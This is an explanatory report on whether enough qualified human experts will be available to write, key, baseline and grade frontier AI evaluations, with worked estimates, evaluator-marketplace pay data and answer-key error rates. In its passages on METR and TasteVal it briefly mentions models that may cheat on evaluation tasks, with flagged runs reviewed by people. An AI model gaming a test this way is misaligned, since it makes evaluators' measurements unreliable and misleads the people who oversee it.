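# Will there be enough qualified human graders for frontier AI evaluations by 2036?

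## What human graders do and what counts as enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the leading ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a model does on them. Developers and outside researchers use evaluations to compare models and to find out what work AI can take on. Epoch AI is a research organisation that builds evaluations, and its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes the questions of whether AI can do a whole job and whether it can carry out AI research by itself.

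In a podcast, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, sorts evaluations by what scores them: a program with a fixed rule, an AI grader (a model that judges another model's output), or a person. Programs did most of the scoring for years because most evaluations had short answers that a program could check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls that kind of evaluation obsolete because the best models now score so high on text-only, easily graded tasks of a few hours that the scores no longer distinguish them (saturation). Among other options, it recommends accepting outputs that are hard to grade, many of which a person has to read and judge.

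### Five jobs

A grader is a person who judges whether, or how well, a model did a task. Grading is one of five jobs that human experts do in evaluations.

Somebody has to write an evaluation's items, meaning its individual questions or tasks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and unpublished. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its parameters. One physicist spent about a day adapting a calculation about black strings from a paper they had co-written.

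Each item also needs an answer key to mark outputs against, and experts get these wrong. When Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they at first counted several of its answers as errors. They went back to the contributors, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model was right in each of those cases. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research and had a referee check each human proof beforehand.

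A human baseline measures how well, or how fast, people do the same tasks as the model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan experiments in AI research. It recruited 24 researchers for 8 tasks, with at least two on each, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

Graders then score the work or compare it with other work. In First Proof, two or three referees rated each of 39 AI-written proofs on a four-step scale from essentially flawless to reject. They knew the AI systems only by animal names. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's evaluation of professional work in 44 occupations, had experts rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by a model and some by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

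The remaining job is adjudication, which means ruling on one disputed point. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, examined why strong models scored badly on six physics evaluations. Of the 308 errors they attributed, 194 came from the question or the answer key, 95 from the automatic scoring and only 19 from the model. One scoring program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. On four of the six evaluations, the physicists reviewed only questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. This saved them time but left out any wrong answers that the scoring had accepted.

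### Work done once and work done for every model

Experts write items, settle answer keys and set baselines once per evaluation. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their eight tasks took about 30 hours to design and build, or 240 hours in total. A script then scored 20 models, and adding another would take no more expert time except to confirm suspected cheating by hand. Chandra and colleagues could similarly score more models without more expert time because they rewrote their problems so that every answer was a number.

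Marking by comparison, however, requires a full new round of grading for each model. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The one-off work returns when an evaluation saturates and somebody has to write a harder one. The host of the Epoch AI podcast said most evaluations stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. Adjudication is harder to classify, because demand for it depends on how many answer keys and scoring rules turn out to be faulty.

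### Who is qualified

A person is qualified to grade a frontier model if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one at the level tested, are independent of the model's developer, and do not rely on the model they are grading.

Organisers usually judge graders' competence by their credentials. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14), a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. But people with good credentials can still lack the skill that matters. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of building financial models, a finance expert marked the human-built models, while annotators with finance degrees and two or three years' experience marked the AI-built ones. The annotators' expertise was mainly in templates, and they had little practice in building models from scratch. A detailed rubric (a list of criteria for marking)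 and an analyst who verified the scorecards probably made up for some of this, but they would help less with an error that the rubric's writers had not foreseen.

A trial is more direct. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study that admitted participants only if the scores they gave a sample dialogue were close to the standard answers. This works as long as someone more capable has settled the standard answers, and at the frontier such a person may be hard to find.

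Competence is also narrow. Chandra and colleagues do not believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and a specialist in one problem's area might not know the terms used in another. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, therefore matched each baseline expert to particular subfields. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers who use expert baselines should report the number of participants, their domains and qualifications, and how they were recruited.

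Evaluations vary in how independent they are of AI companies. First Proof's problem authors had to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. However, the foundation behind the project accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and spent part of its donations from AI companies on modest research funds for the referees. OpenAI ran GDPval, in which its own models competed. The graders worked blind, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that style could reveal which model produced an output, because OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes and Claude's often used the first person. A Claude model still ranked first, so any favour towards OpenAI did not decide the top place.

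The remaining requirement is unaided judgment, meaning that a grader can reach a verdict without relying on an AI model. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their baseline researchers from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. *sudo L7* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, was less strict. When the AI graders were unanimous, the engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. Two engineers agreed on 85% of the criteria, but this may be partly because they had seen the same verdict. Graders can still learn from a model. The physicists who corrected their keys did so because a model had disagreed with them, and they count as qualified if they could follow the calculation and find the mistake themselves.

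### Hours needed and hours available

Whether there are enough graders comes down to a comparison of two sums. The demand side is:

**Marking hours needed per year = models × items × graders per answer × hours per grading × share not left to AI graders**

The supply side is:

**Hours available per year = people in the field × share qualified × share willing × hours each gives per year**

The demand calculation covers only marking, so writing items, preparing answer keys, setting baselines and adjudicating take additional hours. It also assumes that each model gives one answer per item. Its last factor, the share of answers that people mark, can range from one to almost zero. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used an AI grader to judge work on GDPval tasks and checked the grader against human experts on 32 comparisons.

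This example uses invented, round figures. In one year, 50 models each answer 200 evaluation items, and three human graders each spend an hour marking every answer, with no AI grading. Grading them would take 50 × 200 × 3 × 1 = 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time people at roughly 1,760 working hours a year. If the graders were professionals who each gave 50 hours a year, it would take 600 of them.

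GDPval's design needs more grading time. At one hour per comparison, which is a little low, 50 models would need 99,000 hours, or about 56 full-time people. Experts averaged 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, and at that pace the work would need about 100 people. They would be spread over 44 occupations, so each occupation would have to supply one to three. Even a hundred evaluations of this size would need only a small part of a profession as large as accountancy or nursing.

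Total headcount is therefore seldom the limit. Problems arise when items need graders from a thin field, a specialism in which only tens or hundreds of people can judge frontier work. Suppose that 5 of the 200 items in the illustrative case belong to a specialism of 200 people. The table, again with invented figures, compares that specialism with a profession of 100,000 people who could grade the whole evaluation.

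| | Large profession | Thin field |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 100,000 | 200 |
| Share qualified | 50% | 50% |
| Share willing | 20% | 20% |
| Hours each gives per year | 20 | 20 |
| **Hours available** | **200,000** | **400** |
| Items to mark | 200 | 5 |
| **Hours needed for 50 models** | **30,000** | **750** |

The large profession has nearly seven times the grading hours it needs, while the small field has only about half of what it needs. Graders from other fields cannot make up the shortfall because they fail the competence test. However, the result is sensitive to every factor. The small field would have just enough hours if AI graders could safely do half the grading, or if each specialist gave 40 hours a year.

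First Proof shows the same pattern with real people. Thirty referees met for two days, or about a quarter of one person's working year in total. Yet Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three referees for each problem. Scarcity may not be the only reason, since the referees also had to come to Harvard on fixed dates in June.

### Three kinds of shortage

"Not enough graders" can mean that a field has too few people, that they cost too much, or that nobody can judge the work.

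In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists but reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, an evaluation that spans most frontier areas of physics, because they could not find experts in all the required subfields. More money might have brought in a few of those experts from other universities, but beyond that, their number can grow only as fast as the field trains them.

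Cost is the more common complaint. According to RAND, an American policy research institute, crude automatic metrics or costly human grading often hold back the evaluation of open-ended tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among GDPval's limitations, so they offer an automated grader, though they don't consider it a full substitute for human experts. They estimate from median wages that one expert review costs $86, but think the real cost is higher for people this experienced. At $86 each, 1,980 reviews per model cost about $170,000.

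Whether that is too much depends on who pays. Adamczewski says human marking was out of the question when evaluations had about a thousand items, but may make sense for small ones where a single run already costs tens of thousands of dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests measuring evaluation budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that measure $170,000 is trivial, though a university group would struggle to pay it for every new model.

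Paying more helps less when experts are available but cannot reach a verdict. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that after First Proof's informal first round in February 2026, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet for correctness. The way the round was organised was probably part of the difficulty, since all 39 solutions got a verdict in the second round, which had a limit of 12 pages per proof and referees chosen for each problem.

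DeMillo and Lipton (2026) wrote the opinion paper *The Industrialization of Noise* after OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. They argue that a result joins mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that limited human attention will not keep up with output on this scale. Their argument conflates two problems. If there are too many manuscripts, more readers would help, as would computers that check formal proofs. But DeMillo and Lipton also say the proofs are unreadable, and if so, more readers would not help anyone understand them.

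AI developers also compete for these experts, hiring them to produce training data, often through expert marketplaces, which recruit professionals and sell their work to developers. Hours spent on training data reduce the supply of grading hours, and the contract can also mean the expert no longer counts as independent. For example, a mathematician who consulted for an AI company in the summer of 2026 could not have contributed a problem to First Proof.

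## How many experts recent evaluations used and how often they erred

Evaluation organisers often publish how many experts they recruited, and sometimes what they paid them. An early example is *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired 61 contractors who had a PhD or were working towards one, at an estimated average of $95 an hour, to write questions and try to answer each other's. The project cost around $100,000, enough for roughly 1,000 hours at that rate, or a little over two hours per question. Models did badly on GPQA at the start of 2024, but about a year later the best ones were saturating it.

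### People and pay

Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in 2025. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. For the other 1,950 or so questions, the main reward was co-authorship of the paper. Specialists will evidently do some of this work for little or no money when it is occasional and leads to a publication. They may be less willing to mark answers for every new model, because that work seldom leads to one.

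Epoch AI worked with a smaller group of more than 60 mathematicians on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems in tiers of increasing difficulty (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The first three tiers grew to about 300 problems, and Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems in July 2025.

ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) tests professional work in seven areas, including law, finance and medicine. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, recruited experts through direct registration, referrals and outside vendors. Each candidate took an exam in their field and completed a trial task. The experts held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. ByteDance reports over 1,000 experts, but it also reports that they submitted "over 1,000" tasks, and the final set contains 1,346. Each expert could submit at most three tasks, so at least 449 people contributed.

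Each task also needed a reference answer and a rubric averaging 17 criteria, for a total of about 23,000 criteria. An AI model drafted each rubric, an expert reworked it, and a second expert in the same field reviewed every criterion.

| Evaluation | Experts | Items | Items per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 61 | 448 | about 7 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | more than 60 | about 300 | up to 5 |
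| Humanity's Last Exam | nearly 1,000 | 2,500 | about 2.5 |
| XpertBench | at least 449, perhaps over 1,000 | 1,346 | 1 to 3 |
| TheoPhysEval | 32 | 50 | about 1.6 |

The newer projects got fewer items from each person, partly because ByteDance capped submissions to keep its tasks varied. The lower count also fits how narrow expertise is at this level, where a physicist may have only one or two suitable calculations to offer.

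All five of these projects found their experts, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisers fail to find them. A team that finds nobody in a specialism will usually drop that specialism or never publish. Chandra and colleagues invited physicists they knew, so their total of 32 contributors reflects the reach of one network and is weak evidence of how many other physicists would have agreed.

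Gaps in coverage are also hard to interpret. TheoPhysEval has seven problems in quantum field theory and two in particle physics, but some fields produce more hard calculations with checkable answers. The recorded failures tend to be mentioned incidentally, as when Ansari and colleagues left 14 CritPt problems unreviewed. Another comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

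### Wrong answer keys

When Rein and colleagues gave the GPQA questions to other experts in the same field, those experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes the experts recognised in hindsight. In the remaining disagreements, either the question's writer or the second expert could be wrong, so one specialist's answer is a weak check on another's.

Errors were a more serious problem in Humanity's Last Exam. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.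 The two figures measure slightly different things, and FutureHouse relied partly on its own AI search tool.

FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Spending an hour checking each of the 2,500 questions would have taken one person about 1.4 years of full-time work. That is little work for a project with nearly 1,000 contributors, although the organisers would have had to match each question to someone who knew the subject.

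The organisers' selection method probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong key nearly always passes that test. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions, suppose 50 have wrong keys and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. If the models correctly answered 98% of the sound questions, only 19 of those would remain, and 72% of the surviving keys would be wrong. This kind of filter therefore needs more expert checking as models improve.

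FrontierMath seems to have had a lower error rate. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that about one problem in 20 needed correction when mathematicians reviewed a sample a second time. Mathematics may be easier to check, since a reviewer can derive the answer, while a biologist often has to weigh conflicting papers.

Specialists wrote TheoPhysEval's original solutions in their own areas. Chandra and colleagues report that "several" of these solutions turned out to be wrong after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them, but don't give an exact number. If it was at least three, then at least 6% of the original solutions were wrong, and GPT-6 Astra would have scored at most 92% under the original answer key instead of its final 98%.

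The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed in that run is debatable. It asks for a differential equation that would generate a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution plays on the wording of the question.

Comparing a strong model's answers with the key can find errors with little expert time, because experts need to recheck only the items where the two differ. But it can't find mistakes that the model and the expert share, which are a real possibility here because some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions. The key now accepts the conventions that the tested agents chose, so a later model that makes a different but legitimate choice could be marked wrong until a person notices.

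Wrong answer keys matter more as models get better. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, while a weaker model that scores 50% is hardly affected. Near the top, most of a model's apparent errors may actually be the experts' mistakes, as they were in Ansari and colleagues' physics audit. Settling five disputed problems at a day each would take only one working week, but the work has to go to the person who wrote the problem or someone equally specialised, and a small field may have few such people.

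### Timing people on long tasks

Human baselines can take far more hours than answer keys. METR uses them to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, however quickly the model works. METR times people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

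**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used over 800 human runs that took 2,529 hours in total. One of the study's authors later put the cost of baselining at more than $150,000, or about $60 an hour if both figures cover the same runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. These are large professions, so METR was limited mainly by money and time.

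METR could not get reliable human times for every task, so for some it used experts' estimates or the times of people testing the task for faults. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, questions both the measured times and the estimates. METR averaged only successful attempts, mostly cut people off at eight hours, and let them drop tasks they were stuck on. A task that takes people from 1 to 100 hours could therefore get about the same measured time as one that takes from 1 to 10.

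The contributor's complaint about the estimates is based on their own task. Nobody completed it in a baseline run, so METR's estimate depended largely on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but points out that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

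Yet the overall trend hardly changed when the contributor reran the analysis without the estimated tasks. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), similarly found that the doubling time of models' time horizons changes by less than 10% under every variation, although accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

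If METR has understated every human time by half, every model's horizon is also half what it should be, but the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length would distort the growth rate. For instance, if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, it would understate the times for long tasks more than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

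Even with automatic scoring, METR needs people after the baselines are finished. It runs a model six times on each task, and software flags runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says limited capacity is one reason it has not measured every notable model.

### When tasks outgrow the baselines

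The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set, but its *February 2026 progress report* already describes the larger set as nearly saturated. After correcting a mistake in its analysis in March, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval partly to the tasks being nearly saturated, and adds that few of the tasks are very long and that the times people need for those are more often guesses.

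In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long.

Early in 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimated that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human runs in the original study took. The researcher thought this could easily cost over a million dollars, which implies more than $300 an hour, about five times what METR seems to have paid before. At the old rate the cost would be nearer $200,000, but it may be hard to find specialists who will set aside four full days at that rate. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, so the total would rise well above 3,200 hours if half the people gave up partway.

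At 1,760 working hours a year, 3,200 hours is less than two full-time years of work, which the software profession could easily supply. But the hours needed grow as models improve. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the more recent doubling time is about four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. If the tasks had to keep pace, 50 tasks would take 256 hours each after one year, and baselining them twice would take 25,600 hours, or a year's work for about 15 full-time people. After two years a single task would take 2,048 hours, more than a working year, so METR would wait over a year for the first result however many people it hired.

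METR released longer tasks in an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, but the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. METR has therefore extended its scale without most of the human hours that the researcher's calculation called for. Estimates are much cheaper, but the complaint about the 18-hour and 10-hour versions shows how inaccurate they can be.

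The update also includes tasks that people have to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. METR avoids the long human baseline here, but its staff have to read each new model's work. Faisal notes that there are only a few such tasks, so progress on them is hard to predict.

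The researcher who made the 3,200-hour estimate also forecast that, if AI progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. This looks plausible for automatically scored tasks, since the best models are already too capable for METR's earlier set of tasks. It is less convincing for tasks like the evaluation designs, which models still fail. If those tasks remain useful for longer, organisers will probably rely on them more, which will require more graders.

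### Useful life

An evaluation's useful life is the time from its release to its saturation. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That gives a useful life of 14 months, though the true figure may be a little lower because an evaluation stops separating the best models before one of them gets almost everything right.

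Other evaluations stayed useful for less time. METR described its expanded task set as nearly saturated in February 2026, and by May it was warning about measurements above 16 hours. The best agent almost saturated TheoPhysEval when it came out in October 2026, but the evaluation still separates weaker agents. For example, one based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems with web access. Chandra and colleagues chose the problems in TheoPhysEval to represent real research and kept those that AI could solve, so they were not trying to make the evaluation last.

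A shorter useful life means that experts have to write replacements more often:

**Expert hours per year of measurement = hours to build the evaluation ÷ useful life in years**

The table applies this to an evaluation that takes 3,200 expert hours to build, the same number as in the baselining estimate.

| Useful life | Expert hours per year of measurement |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1,067 |
| 14 months (as for FrontierMath Tier 4) | 2,743 |
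| 8 months | 4,800 |
| 4 months | 9,600 |

Cutting the useful life from three years to four months raises the yearly requirement ninefold, to 9,600 hours. Even so, that is the work of five or six full-time people, which is manageable for one evaluation in a large profession. The bigger difficulty is that each replacement may take more hours to build and have a shorter useful life. If the next version takes twice as many hours to build and lasts half as long, the hours needed per year quadruple.

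Building an evaluation also takes calendar time. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold during a six-month build. Its builders therefore have to set tasks well beyond what current models can do. At that level, they have no model attempts to learn from and are more likely to make mistakes.

TheoPhysEval shows why extra hours alone may not be enough. One contributor spent a day on the black-string problem. If that was typical, the 50 problems took around 400 hours in total, or 12 to 13 hours for each of the 32 contributors. They could probably spare that much time again next year. But the organisers had already asked for the hardest problems that fitted their rules, and GPT-6 Astra solved all but one. Another 50 calculations of the same kind would probably saturate just as fast.

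Harder problems might take each contributor weeks. They could also test skills other than calculation, such as choosing which question is worth working on. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are still poor at this. Physicists only partly agree on what makes a question interesting, so graders couldn't rely on an answer key, and several physicists would have to judge each answer.

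## What the market for expert evaluators shows

An organiser who needs several experts to judge each answer can hire them through a marketplace. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a hiring tool, is among the largest. Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, micro1 and Handshake, which recruits through its academic network. Investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

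The trade began with general annotators, who label images, tag videos or compare chatbot replies without specialist training. By late 2025 some buyers wanted fewer of them. Business Insider reported that Scale AI had cut a team of generalist contractors, and that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off more than 500 data labellers as it moved towards better-paid specialists. That autumn Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said his company paid $95 an hour on average, while Scale AI and Surge AI paid about $30. Foody had an interest in making Mercor look better than its rivals, but the layoffs are also consistent with a shift from low-paid annotation to professional judgment.

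### Five million people and 30,000 workers

Mercor publishes more figures than most of its competitors. The table below draws on *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's website, and Sacra, an investment research firm whose counts may be some months older.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People in Mercor's network | more than 5 million | Foody |
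| People Mercor has ever hired | more than 100,000 | Sacra |
| People working in a given week | more than 30,000 | Sacra |
| Average contracted rate | $91 an hour | Mercor |
| Daily payments to contractors | more than $4 million | Mercor |

The five million people Foody describes as "getting paid to train frontier AI models" can't all be getting paid at the same time, because $4 million a day split among them is 80 cents each. Most have probably signed up but never had a contract. Sacra puts Mercor's talent pool at just over 300,000.

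The payments are a better guide to how much work people do. At $91 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 44,000 hours of work, or roughly ten hours a week for each of 30,000 active contractors. Grading 50 models on the scale of GDPval would take 99,000 hours, which Mercor's contractors work in a little over two days. Evaluations probably account for only a small part of the contractors' hours, since AI developers also buy training data from Mercor.

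Neither the network nor the payroll shows how many people can judge frontier work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that only a small group at the top of each profession can write the hardest evaluation items. These people need deep knowledge of the field, judgment that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. Esposito and Zhang think ten thousand less expert people could not replace a hundred who have all four, because the larger group would mostly write items that the best models already solve.

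They call this group "the evaluative 1%". The number gives a sense of scale, although it is a label rather than a measurement. One percent of five million is 50,000 people, but one percent of the 30,000 who work in a given week is only 300. Those 300 are spread over every field that Mercor recruits from, so a narrow specialism might have one of them or none.

The 1% figure is too strict for grading, however. A cardiologist can tell that a treatment plan is dangerous without knowing how to write a test that would trick a model into proposing it. So more people can grade than can write the hardest items, although in fields with few experts the two groups may be nearly the same.

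### What has happened to pay

If demand for experts were growing faster than supply, pay should be rising quickly, but average pay at Mercor has barely moved. It was $95 an hour in autumn 2025 according to Foody, $86 in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and $91 in late 2026 according to the company's website. Mercor's daily payments rose from about $2 million in January 2026 to more than $4 million late in the year. Dividing these payments by the hourly rates gives about 23,000 hours a day in January and 44,000 late in the year, so Mercor bought nearly twice as many hours while raising its average rate by about 6%.

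This calculation is rough. The average could have stayed flat because Mercor added lower-paid kinds of work while its specialists got large raises. Layoffs elsewhere may also have made more people available than a stronger job market would have. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of professionals willing to do this work.

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, attributes expert rates of $75 to $200 an hour to a "genuine supply constraint", but it also warns that expert jobs can be harder to find. Both could be true if Mercor has too few people in a few specialisms and too many in the rest. However, Mercor is recruiting, so it has a reason to tell applicants that they are scarce.

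Some advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. Attorneys far outnumber the people who can judge frontier work in condensed matter physics, so scarcity alone does not explain these rates. They probably also reflect what these experts could earn elsewhere. Many experienced American attorneys bill clients several hundred dollars an hour, although they pay for offices and staff out of that.

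Rates also vary widely between marketplaces. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform in a typical category of work offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. That category is broad enough to include very different jobs, and contractors don't always receive the advertised rate. But if every platform were struggling to find the same people, one offering $24 would have trouble hiring anybody.

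Mercor's own forecasts also suggest that it does not expect experts to become much scarcer. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than a year earlier, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter. Mercor expects it to reach 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors. A company that expected experts to become much scarcer would normally plan for them to take a larger share. However, the forecast may depend on selling more software, and Mercor made it for investors.

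### The premium in micro1's data

Averages can hide high prices for the hardest work, so it helps to compare what individual professionals earn with their usual pay. Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company sells the kind of labor that the paper describes as scarce. The fuller study of the data was still in preparation when the paper came out in May 2026, so outsiders have had little to check.

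On average, these professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour on micro1 than they reported earning in their main jobs. The premium was close to zero for routine tasks and reached 35 to 50% for the quarter of people with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials.

Esposito and Zhang also sorted the tasks into four groups by difficulty, using a score that combined a difficulty rating, the time a task took and how much the quality of the work varied. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, they found that people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter. In law, the extra pay went mainly to work on statutes and on cases without a close precedent. In medicine, it went to unusual presentations that require a doctor to combine several kinds of evidence.

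The next table shows what these percentages would mean for someone whose main job pays $100 an hour.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Main job | $100 |
| Routine tasks on micro1 | about $100 |
| Average on micro1 | $115–125 |
| Top quarter on micro1 | $135–150 |
| Overtime at time and a half | $150 |

Even the top quarter earns no more than the standard American overtime rate, which employers pay existing staff for extra hours. Contractors also give up paid leave, health insurance and pension contributions. If those benefits are worth $30 for every $100 of wages, a contractor who left a job for micro1 would need a 30% premium to break even, and the average professional in the data would be worse off. Someone who keeps a main job and its benefits gains the whole premium.

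Part of the 28-point gap may be pay for the risk of having work rejected rather than for rare skill. That risk may be higher for harder tasks with more variable quality scores. Esposito and Zhang report that the premium stays large after adjusting for completion time, which makes extra effort a less likely explanation, but they don't give the adjusted figure.

The data also cover only people who chose to work for micro1. Professionals whose main jobs paid more than micro1 offered would mostly not have joined, which makes the average premium look higher than a typical professional would get. The same selection could also hide a severe shortage. If micro1 looked for a specialist in a small branch of chemistry and every candidate refused, no wage would enter the data, and the premium would look as modest as it does now.

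A premium of 15 to 50% is therefore good evidence against a severe shortage in the large professions that micro1 recruits from, at least for work of the difficulty its clients pay for. It provides very little evidence about fields with few experts.

Esposito and Zhang would object that pay understates how much society needs expert evaluators. In their formal model, regulators and the public benefit from a good evaluation without paying for it, so its builders spend too little and offer experts too little. If they are right, part of the problem is a shortage of buyers, and more funding would raise both pay and the number of applicants.

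### Who takes the work, and who stays

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists four groups who do this work: professionals who have lost corporate jobs, writers and artists without enough work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a poor job market. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more.

These groups are useful to evaluators in different ways. A tax accountant who lost a job last month has recent experience and plenty of free time. A practising surgeon stays up to date but may have only two or three hours a week. Someone who has just finished a doctorate may know a narrow subject better than the accountant or surgeon knows their field, but has not had to deal with the consequences of professional mistakes. Mercor's average of about ten hours a week could come from people who choose to work part time or from people who want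 full-time work and can't get it.

*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-hand account by someone from the television industry, describes a project that was meant to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. The writer got ten hours a week for two weeks, with frequent stops, and then the project ended one morning without notice. In total, the writer got 20 of the roughly 170 hours planned.

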